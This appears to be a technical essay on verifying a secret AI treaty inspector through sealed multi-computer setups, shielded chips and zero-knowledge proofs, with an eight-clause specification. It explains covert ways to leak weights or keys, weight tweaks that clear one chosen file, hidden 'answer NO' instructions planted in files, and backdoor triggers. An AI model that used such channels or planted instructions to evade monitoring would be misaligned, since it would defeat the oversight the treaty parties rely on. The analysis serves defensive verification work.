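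Cankaya's system is for checking what a rival state's AI data centres are doing. The state keeps its records secret but commits to them with hashes, and the other side later picks random records to examine. For a hidden update, the inspectorate would hold the secrets. It would open its commitment only inside a guarded set of at least three computers, cut off from the outside except for a few controlled optical links. The inspectorate, the inspected parties and a third party each trust a different computer, and those three computers come from different supply chains.

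Optical splitters copy every input to all three computers. A splitter is made of fused glass strands and has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Each computer checks the weights against the commitment and runs the tests. A result leaves the machine only if all three computers produce the same one, so one rigged computer can't cause a false pass. The computers can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy arithmetic. When they recheck an old verdict, a much simpler device gives the chip the inputs but not the claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't repeat it.

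The parties' computer now holds a readable copy of the hidden weights, and it could leak them through tiny variations in its light signals. To prevent this, the inspectorate's equipment converts the outgoing light into electrical signals and back, at randomised times. A splitter returns a copy to the parties' computer, which confirms that the inspectorate hasn't changed the message.

If a hidden channel still leaks 1,000 bits per second, a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take 16 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. An evader could learn from a single bit whether a disguise works. A computer can leak that bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because everyone outside notices that no result has appeared. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

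Requiring all three computers to agree also gives each side a veto. An inspected party that preferred the old inspector could make its computer reject every update. The other two computers would outvote it, but this settles the dispute only if everyone accepts the third party as neutral.

Computers that follow the protocol can also get different results, because floating-point rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Cankaya proposes recording the hardware, software and batch sizes so that the other computers can add the numbers in the original order. An inspector that uses only whole numbers avoids this problem.

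After the test, the computers have to erase the weights. Cankaya suggests filling their memory with random data and then demanding random pieces of it before a deadline. A computer that had secretly kept the weights would not have room for all the data. The whole process takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives.

Cankaya puts the computers inside the facility of the side that holds the secrets, so its data never leave, even encrypted. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that states would build, maintain and guard together. One state would send encrypted data that it had committed to, the other would send secret tests, and both would receive only the results. This might suit an inspectorate with 30 member states better, since giving each state a computer with a veto would be unworkable.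 Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, but they list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre among the problems that still need research.

### What a proof rests on

An inspected party can check a proof without trusting anyone else's hardware, but it still relies on certain calculations being too hard for the inspectorate and on the code being correct. The equations must describe every step of the inspector, because the inspectorate could put any number into an omitted step. The parties must also have chosen the right statement to prove.

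Researchers have found flaws in deployed proof systems, including some that would have let a prover get false statements accepted. Such a failure can go unnoticed, because a proof of a false statement may look just like a valid one. The parties can reduce the risk by having several teams write separate verifier programs and running all of them on the same proof. This protects against a mistake in one program, but not against a mistake in the equations they all share.

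Like zero-knowledge proofs, sealed machines depend on correct code, and usually on more of it, because they run an operating system and the software that serves the model. They also use cryptography to encrypt inputs and sign results, so a mathematical breakthrough could affect both approaches.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement doesn't name the weakened methods or mention zero-knowledge proofs, so it isn't publicly known whether the findings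 affect the assumptions behind zkML.

Outsiders have tried to guess which methods are weak. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the US National Security Agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic curves provide groups that work like the numbers modulo 23 in the earlier examples but are far larger. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince later backed off and recommended the agency's guidelines, which Shostack finds unclear.

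A day after the joint statement, the Ethereum Foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a privacy app, to withdraw their funds because today's computers could attack a cryptographic system it uses (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Like zkML, Tornado Cash relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which it uses to hide which deposit a withdrawal came from. The foundation said that ordinary Ethereum wallets were safe. zkML systems use different curves and hash functions, so each would need a separate check.

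Jolt Atlas hides its messages in Pedersen commitments, which in practice use elliptic curves, so it would be at risk if its curves were weak. In the toy example, a cheat who knows how 2 and 3 are related can open the commitment 18 as 5 points instead of 7. The same trick in a full-size system could let an inspectorate pass the tests with one model and inspect with another.

The numbers inside Pedersen commitments would still be secret, because hiding them doesn't depend on any calculation being hard. But if the inspectorate sent the weights to a sealed machine under weak encryption, anyone who had recorded the transmission could eventually read them. Cankaya's rule that secret data never leave the building protects against this. Weak signatures would also let a cheat forge the chip's reports.

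Old proofs also lose some of their value. A proof from 2025 is convincing only if the inspectorate could not have exploited the weakness then, and the two companies are not publishing the exact dates of their discoveries.

Proof systems that commit with hash functions instead of curves look safer. Systems that use small primes, as Sable does, usually commit this way. One of the NIST standards, the signature method SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, so the joint statement suggests that the standard hash functions are sound. But many proof systems use newer hash functions, which take less computation to prove things about and have had less scrutiny.

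Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues that hash functions should resist AI better than lattices because hash functions have fewer patterns. Lattices are the grids of points in many dimensions behind most post-quantum encryption. Ben-Sasson co-invented a family of hash-based proofs called STARKs and runs a company built on them, so he has an interest in the answer. His more general advice, to avoid depending on one kind of mathematics, seems sound. In late November, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on some lattices that would need a far more powerful quantum computer than any today. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

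The parties should therefore agree in advance on a second proof system with a different mathematical basis. To switch, the inspectorate would commit to the weights again under the new system and prove that both commitments are to the same weights. It has to do this while the old commitment is still binding, because once it isn't, the inspectorate could open it to show any weights it liked.

### Cost, size and later checks

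Until recently, cost was the main argument for sealed machines. As late as February, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use and infeasible for large models. FlashProve and Sable have since narrowed the gap considerably:

| Method | What the parties rely on | Size of inspector | Computing, compared with an ordinary run | Who can check the result later |
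|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded chip | The chip maker, guards and reviewed code | Any model that fits on the shielded chips | Usually a few percent more | Anyone who trusts the chip's signature |
| Three computers | Their own computer, optical parts and guards | Any model that fits on the computers | At least three times as much | Only those who trust one of the computers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematical assumptions, the verifier's code and the equations | 400 billion parameters with 1,024 tokens, or 32 billion with 16,384 | 41 to 94 times as much | Anyone who has the proof |

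A state that joins the treaty ten years later can still check an old proof on its own computer, provided that the proof system is still secure. If the test was run on the three computers instead, the state would have to trust the people who were there. But if the inspectorate keeps the old weights, new members could ask for new tests by any of these methods, because the weights can still be checked against the commitment.

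Proofs still take too much compute for very large volumes of requests. Cankaya imagines a state with 200,000 AI chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If an inspector read every request, at 1,024 tokens each, proving all the verdicts at FlashProve's speed would take about 1.8 million H100s, nine times as many chips as the state has.

### Machines for every verdict and proofs for a sample

An inspectorate could instead compute every verdict in a sealed machine and prove only a random sample. The parties would draw the sample after the machine had signed the verdicts, so the inspectorate wouldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove. If a proof contradicted a signed verdict, the parties would know that the machine had failed or that someone had tampered with it. The machine and the proofs would need to use the same whole-number weights, since otherwise a mismatch could be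 a rounding error.

Cankaya uses the same statistics as for false alarms in a challenge set. If 0.1% of the verdicts are false, checking 3,000 randomly chosen verdicts with proofs has a 95% chance of finding at least one false verdict. At 1,024 tokens each, the proofs would take about eight hours on one H100, whether the inspectorate had issued 100,000 verdicts or 17 billion.

A sample that small is unlikely to catch an inspectorate that cheats rarely. If 10 verdicts out of 100,000 are false, proving 3,000 verdicts has only a 26% chance of exposing any of them, and a single false verdict would be missed 97% of the time. An accused party should therefore be able to demand a proof of any YES verdict against it. A false NO is harder to catch, because the party that benefits won't complain. The other parties could each be allowed to choose a certain number of verdicts for proof, without seeing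 the files.

Pal and colleagues describe a less computationally intensive way to check that a provider is running the right model. The user hides three known tokens at random places in an encrypted text and compares the model's outputs for them with a stored fingerprint. Even one step of fine-tuning changed the fingerprint by at least 471 units, while honest runs on different batches differed by at most 11. The method assumes public weights, but a sealed machine could record the fingerprints of a hidden version while testing it. The check would detect a substituted model but not a small change to one calculation. A provider that falsified the result for one random token in a 1,000-token file would miss all three known tokens 99.7% of the time.

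For the most important claims, such as the test results of a new version, the parties could require both a proof and a pass from a sealed machine. Suppose each method has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets the inspectorate cheat. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both methods fail is 0.25%. But using both makes a leak more likely, because either one could reveal the weights. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%.

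The flaws might not be independent, either. If the chip's signatures and the proof system's commitments use the same elliptic curve, one attack on that curve could break both. The parties could reduce this risk by combining a hash-based proof with a chip that signs its reports with one of NIST's lattice-based standards.

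## A sample inspector specification, clause by clause

Suppose that 30 states share an AI inspector and let the inspectorate retrain it in secret, as long as every new version meets this invented specification:

1. Every party faces the same version.
2. Only a fixed set of verdicts can leave the system.
3. Training used only the agreed data and steps.
4. False alarms on compliant files stay below 0.1%.
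5. A party's identity does not change the verdict.
6. The new version agrees with the old one on settled cases.
7. The inspector flags only breaches of the agreed rules.
8. The inspector has no hidden behaviour.

To prove a clause, the inspectorate first has to turn it into an exact statement about a calculation. This is easier for some clauses if the statement covers the ordinary program around the model as well as the weights. Let $r$ be the code that prepares a file $x$, $f_\theta$ the hidden model, whose raw output could be any text, and $g$ the code that turns this output into a verdict. The verdict of the whole system is then

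$$V(x)=g(f_\theta(r(x))).$$

Only the weights $\theta$ have to stay secret. The parties can read $r$ and $g$.

### One version for everyone

Clause 1 formally requires that the weights $\theta$ behind one published commitment $C$ satisfy $y=V(x)$ for every verdict $y$ that the inspectorate issues on any party's file $x$. A proof of inference shows exactly this, and FlashProve has scaled such proofs to 400 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework designed to scale to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. The framework proves small pieces of the computation separately and merges the proofs into one of constant size.

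The parties also have to know that they all hold the same $C$. A dishonest inspectorate could send one commitment to its friends and another to everyone else, and every proof would still be valid. The parties can expose this by comparing their 32-byte values.

A funding agency that scores grant proposals with a language model has a similar problem, because applicants would write for the model if they knew how it worked. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) suggests that the agency sign a list of hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt and software. The agency would then enter the list in a public log, where any later change would be noticed. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, since the agency has an interest in what it contains.

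An update in the middle of a round of inspections would break clause 1, so the parties could require each version to inspect everyone before the next one replaces it.

### Disclosed code around a hidden model

If clause 2 were a condition on the weights, it would require $f_\theta(x)$ to be YES or NO for every possible file $x$. Nobody can test every file, and certified bounds, which cover untested inputs, have only reached networks of 2.9 million parameters.

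The parties can avoid the problem by having $g$ compare the model's scores for the words YES and NO and output the word with the higher score. Clause 2 then holds for all weights, even if someone has trained the model to recite encryption keys. The parties can confirm this by reading a few lines of code.

The inspectorate still has to prove that it ran $g$, but this adds only one comparison to the proof of each verdict. Proofs can also cover more complicated code. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) extends them from a model's answers to an AI agent's whole run, including its calls to outside tools, whose results a dishonest provider could otherwise make up.

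The number of permitted verdicts limits how much a rigged inspector can leak. A YES or NO verdict carries one bit. If the inspector may also name which of 20 rules a party broke, there are 21 possible verdicts, or about 4.4 bits per file. Over 1,000 files, that is enough to leak 17 encryption keys of 256 bits each. If the inspector instead gives one YES or NO for the whole inspection, leaking a single key would take 64 years at four inspections a year. But an accused party would then learn little about what it had supposedly done wrong.

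Ammann makes a related argument about powerful AI systems in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. Nobody can prove that an inspector's verdict is correct in this sense, but limiting the possible outputs doesn't require such a proof.

A short verdict doesn't give the accused party any reasons. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor running in a shielded chip answers a fixed number of questions and records its full reasoning in a report, encrypted so that only the audited party can read it. That party can later use the report in court. If the inspector is hidden, such a report would show an evader how the new version reaches its verdicts, so the inspectorate should encrypt it for an appeal panel instead.

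Clause 5 can be met in much the same way. It requires $V(x_a)=V(x_b)$ whenever the files $x_a$ and $x_b$ differ only in the parties' names. For a full-sized language model, the inspectorate could prove this only for one file and one list of names at a time.

Removing the names before the file reaches the model is easier. If $r$ replaces every party's name with the word PARTY, then $r(x_a)=r(x_b)$. The model receives identical inputs, so it must give identical outputs as long as any random seed is also the same. This again holds for all weights, so the parties need to check only $r$.

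A theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) supports building the property into the inspector. One of its examples is the requirement that a program publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has read. No general procedure can confirm every program that meets this requirement, or every program that violates it. If computation is limited, as it is for an inspector, a checker can always find the answer, but no checker is both always right and fast. But a program that deletes the memo before doing anything else is easy to check.

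Bicakci's design includes a preparation step of this kind. It records a hash of the original file, removes comments, hidden layers and metadata such as the author's name, and records a second hash of what remains. An auditor can use the hashes to check that the agency scored the submitted file and prepared it by the agreed procedure. The step also checks for hidden instructions to the model, such as "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page. An inspected party might well hide the instruction "answer NO" in the same way.

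Bicakci relies on a shielded chip to show that the code ran, but an inspectorate could use a zero-knowledge proof instead. An inspected party checking its own verdict doesn't need a proof of the preparation step $r$, since it can run $r$ on its own file. Its rivals may not see the file, so the inspectorate has to include $r$ in the proof it gives them.

Removing names doesn't remove every clue. Suppose a file records that "the Norwegian defence ministry bought 400 processors for 120 million kroner". After $r$ replaces the ministry's name, the currency still points to Norway or Denmark. The code could convert all amounts to dollars, but spelling, suppliers and the layout of forms also differ between countries. Bicakci cites a study in which language models' scores for grant proposals varied with length and framing, and with signs of the applicant's institution.

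Because $r$ is public, the parties can measure how much it misses by training their own model to predict which of the 30 states wrote a prepared file. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, a biased inspector could probably recognise the states too, and the parties should improve $r$ or compare false-alarm rates between countries.

Sometimes a state's identity matters legally, for instance because the treaty allows one state more chips than another. The code can then replace the state's name with its chip limit in the model's input.

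### Agreed data and steps

Clause 3 is about the past, so code around the finished model can't help. If $U$ is the agreed training step and $B_t$ the batch of files used in step $t$, the statement is

$$\theta_{t+1}=U(\theta_t,B_t),\qquad B_t\subseteq D,\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the old version, $\theta_T$ the new one and $D$ the committed dataset. The inspectorate also has to prove whatever the parties have agreed about $D$, such as a maximum number of files from each country.

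This requires a proof of training. Such proofs have been demonstrated on models with up to 13 billion parameters for a step of low-rank fine-tuning, but only up to about 10 million for training all the weights. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step, less than the 22 minutes given in the February 2024 version of the Kaizen paper. At 882 seconds per step, 1,000 steps would take about ten days.

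Liang and colleagues also list a system that proves a different property of training, differential privacy, which means that adding or removing any one file hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. This would reassure a party worried that one of its confidential files was used. But the proof took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. Differential privacy also gives little protection against 200 planted files, because the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of files.

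A proof of clause 3 still leaves open whether the labels in $D$ are right.

### False alarms and settled cases

Clause 4 depends on which compliant files the inspector will see. If $P$ is the mix of files from which the parties draw their tests, the statement is

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[V(x)=\text{YES}]<0.001.$$

The inspectorate can support this with proven test results on files that the parties draw after it commits to the weights. zkLLMPoT's estimates for such tests cover models with up to 13 billion parameters. For larger models, the inspectorate could use FlashProve's proofs of verdicts.

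The result does not cover files unlike those in $P$. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, though a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of such a record. They add that the estimate could become wrong if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars. Similarly, states may change their record-keeping once an AI inspector starts reading their files, which could change the false-alarm rate.

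Random tests are still better suited to measuring false alarms than missed violations, because only an evader searches for files that the inspector will misclassify. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT's safeguards were tested for months before its release, yet users found ways around them within a day.

Clause 6 rules out an inspector that always answers NO, as long as the settled cases include confirmed violations. If $S$ is the set of settled cases, the parties could require

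$$V_{\text{new}}(x)=V_{\text{old}}(x)\quad\text{for at least 99.5\% of the files } x \text{ in } S.$$

The new version may change at most ten verdicts across 2,000 settled cases. The list of cases is fixed, so this limit can be checked exactly, without statistics. If the old verdicts are already on record and each file has 1,024 tokens, proving the new verdicts would take about five hours at FlashProve's speed.

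Updates can easily fail this test. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on specialist texts improved models on those texts and made them worse on others. The loss, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical text, but this kind of training raised it from 1.19 to 1.63 on the kind of text the model was originally trained on.

Enforcing clause 6 with disclosed code would be a mistake, because the code could keep a list of the settled files and return the old verdict for each one. The new version would then agree with the old one on all 2,000 cases, but the parties would have learned nothing about how the new version treats a new file.

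### How far the weights moved

An inspectorate might offer a cheaper kind of reassurance, a proof that the update barely changed the weights:

$$-\delta\le\theta_{\text{new},i}-\theta_{\text{old},i}\le\delta\quad\text{for every weight } i.$$

This is easy to prove. Both versions consist of committed whole numbers, so the inspectorate subtracts one from the other and proves that each difference appears in a short table of permitted values. In *Certified but Private*, PANDA uses range proofs of this type for its own calculations. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 32 billion lookups per update, compared with the 700 billion that Sable needs for a single file of 16,384 tokens.

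The parties learn very little about the verdicts from the proof, because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose an inspector's last step multiplies each of 5,120 activations, each +1 or −1, by its own weight and answers YES if the sum of the products is positive. The weights are multiples of 1/128, and no weight may change by more than 1/128, the smallest possible change.

A dishonest inspectorate picks one incriminating file that it wants to clear. It lowers each weight whose activation on that file is +1 and raises each weight whose activation is −1. Every change reduces the sum for that file by 1/128, so together they reduce it by 40, which could easily turn a YES into a NO. On an unrelated file, about half the changes raise the sum and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum typically moves by only about 0.6, so ordinary test files would hardly show any difference.

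Large changes to the weights can also be harmless. If someone multiplies all the weights leading into a ReLU by 10 and divides all those leading out of it by 10, every verdict stays the same. A limit on weight changes could therefore reject a harmless update and accept a dangerous one. Such a limit is useful mainly when it is zero for some layers, because meeting it then proves that the update did not change them.

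### Rules stated in words

Clause 7 ought to mean that, for every file $x$,

$$V(x)=\text{YES}\;\Rightarrow\;B(x)=1,$$

where $B(x)$ is 1 if the file shows a breach of the agreed rules and 0 if it doesn't. To prove this, the inspectorate would need $B$ as a formula that a computer can evaluate.

If the rule is that a company must not store user data unsafely, the parties could write a formula for one kind of breach, such as a database column with unencrypted passwords. But data can also be unsafe because a backup sits on a public server or an engineer emailed the key to a contractor. Whether a case counts as a breach may depend on how sensitive the data are and who can reach them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about requiring machines to "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies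 the circumstances.

If the parties had a formula that handled all such cases correctly, they could run it on the files and wouldn't need an AI inspector. If they instead defined a breach as whatever the inspector flags, clause 7 would hold for every inspector, including one that flags lawful chip research.

Dalrymple and colleagues face this difficulty on a larger scale. They want powerful AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of safety. Their approach needs a model of how the world works, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. They accept that a word like "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

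"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which captures everything humans might want. Rules written in ordinary language and applied by an AI are at level 2. Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties are at level 3, and most of clauses 1 to 6 belong there.

They also discuss ways to deal with vague terms, but each has a problem when applied to clause 7. The parties could replace "breach" with something measurable that usually accompanies one, such as a chip purchase without a licence number, but evaders would then add licence numbers. The parties could instead train a second model on labelled examples and use it as $B$. The inspectorate could prove that the inspector agrees with the second model on a set of files, but the parties would still have to establish that the second model is right.

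A more promising suggestion comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who note that a whole system can sometimes have an exact specification even if one of its parts can't. Engineers can define a collision, for example, without defining what it means for a car's camera software to recognise every object correctly. For the inspector, $g$ could let a YES through only if the model points to a passage that meets an exact test, such as containing a password in plain text. Clause 7 would then hold for that rule whatever the weights were. But the inspector could no longer report breaches that nobody had written a test for, and the parties wanted an AI mainly to find those.

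Critics doubt that formal guarantees can deal with the most serious risks from AI. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal methods to check for bugs in the onboard software of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021, but according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone can define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

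In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. Zero-knowledge proofs can close the second gap. Clause 7 is an example of the first, because what it specifies differs from the property people want.

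Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that other approaches to AI safety also struggle to capture what people intend, and that many people can at least read and criticise an explicit specification. Ammann also suggested that parties who don't trust each other could verify safety properties in zero knowledge. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible".

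The two sides mostly have different properties in mind. One of Ammann's examples, a proof that a computing cluster stayed below an agreed amount of training, is as exact as clause 3. The critics' examples, such as misinformation, are as vague as clause 7. Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety "seems intractable" for chatbots because natural language is open-ended, and recommends the approach for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. An inspector that reads emails and contracts also has to handle natural language, so it is closer to the chatbot.

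The later history of the British research programme behind this work supports the same conclusion. The programme, which Ammann directs, set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Such tools could be very useful for checking $r$ and $g$, which are ordinary programs.

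The difficulty with clause 7 is stating it formally, so better AI provers won't solve it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to explain the difference between stating a claim and proving it. The proof is hundreds of pages long, but once it is written in a formal language, a computer can check it, and a human has to confirm only that the short formal statement means what it should. Clause 7 has no such formal statement. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), finds no system that can reliably turn ambiguous requirements into correct and complete formal ones across open-ended tasks. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating human intentions into something a machine can check is not yet a proper engineering discipline.

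The parties can still test samples. They could appoint a panel of experts and require that, with 95% confidence, the panel would agree with at least 99% of the inspector's accusations. If the panel examines 299 random accusations and finds a real breach in every one, the inspector passes. If the inspector makes only ten accusations a year, collecting that many would take about 30 years, so the parties would have to add test files close to the line between lawful and unlawful. The result would also depend on the panel, whose members may disagree about those files.

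AI can help find such files. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. The parties could use it to look for files that get different verdicts under two readings of a rule, decide those cases together, and add them to the settled cases in clause 6.

### Hidden behaviour

Clause 8 might require that inserting an irrelevant detail $t$ into a file never changes the verdict:

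$$V(x\text{ with }t)=V(x)\quad\text{for every file } x \text{ and every irrelevant } t.$$

But "irrelevant" is as hard to define as "breach". A changed date in a footnote may not matter, or it may show that a purchase took place after a ban. Even with a perfect definition, finding all hidden behaviour by testing is theoretically impossible.

The inspectorate can offer partial evidence, such as proofs about the training data or a search for triggers inside a sealed machine. Disclosed code also limits what hidden behaviour can do. If $r$ removes letterheads, metadata and invisible characters, a trigger has to be in the visible text that remains. Since $g$ outputs only YES or NO, a triggered model can do no more than give the wrong verdict or leak one bit.

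### The clauses compared

The sizes in this table are for language models, except the 10 million parameters in clause 3, which are for an image network.

| Clause | Formal statement | What fits best | Model size reached | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same version | $y=V(x)$ for every verdict, with one commitment | Proof of inference and a public log | 400 billion parameters | Whether the version is any good |
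| 2. Fixed verdicts | $V(x)$ is YES or NO for every $x$ | Disclosed code $g$, covered by the proof of each verdict | Same as clause 1, since the code works with any weights | Leaks through timing or through the verdicts themselves |
| 3. Agreed training | Each step follows from the last, using committed files | Proof of training | 13 billion for low-rank fine-tuning, 10 million for all weights | Whether the labels are right |
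| 4. Few false alarms | The chance of a YES on a compliant file is below 0.001 | Proven test results on files drawn after the commitment | 13 billion by zkLLMPoT's estimates, 400 billion with proofs of verdicts | The rate on files unlike the test files |
| 5. Identity | $r(x_a)=r(x_b)$, so $V(x_a)=V(x_b)$ | Disclosed code $r$, covered by the proof of each verdict | Same as clause 1, since the code works with any weights | Bias based on clues that $r$ misses |
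| 6. Settled cases | At least 99.5% of verdicts on a fixed list stay the same | Proven test results | Same as clause 4 | Verdicts on new cases |
| 7. Only real breaches | None that covers all the rules | Expert review of samples, and exact tests for a few rules | Same as clause 1 for the verdicts that experts review | Whether untested accusations are justified |
| 8. No hidden behaviour | None that covers every trigger | Checks on training data, searches for triggers, disclosed code | No complete proof at any useful size | Triggers that the checks miss |
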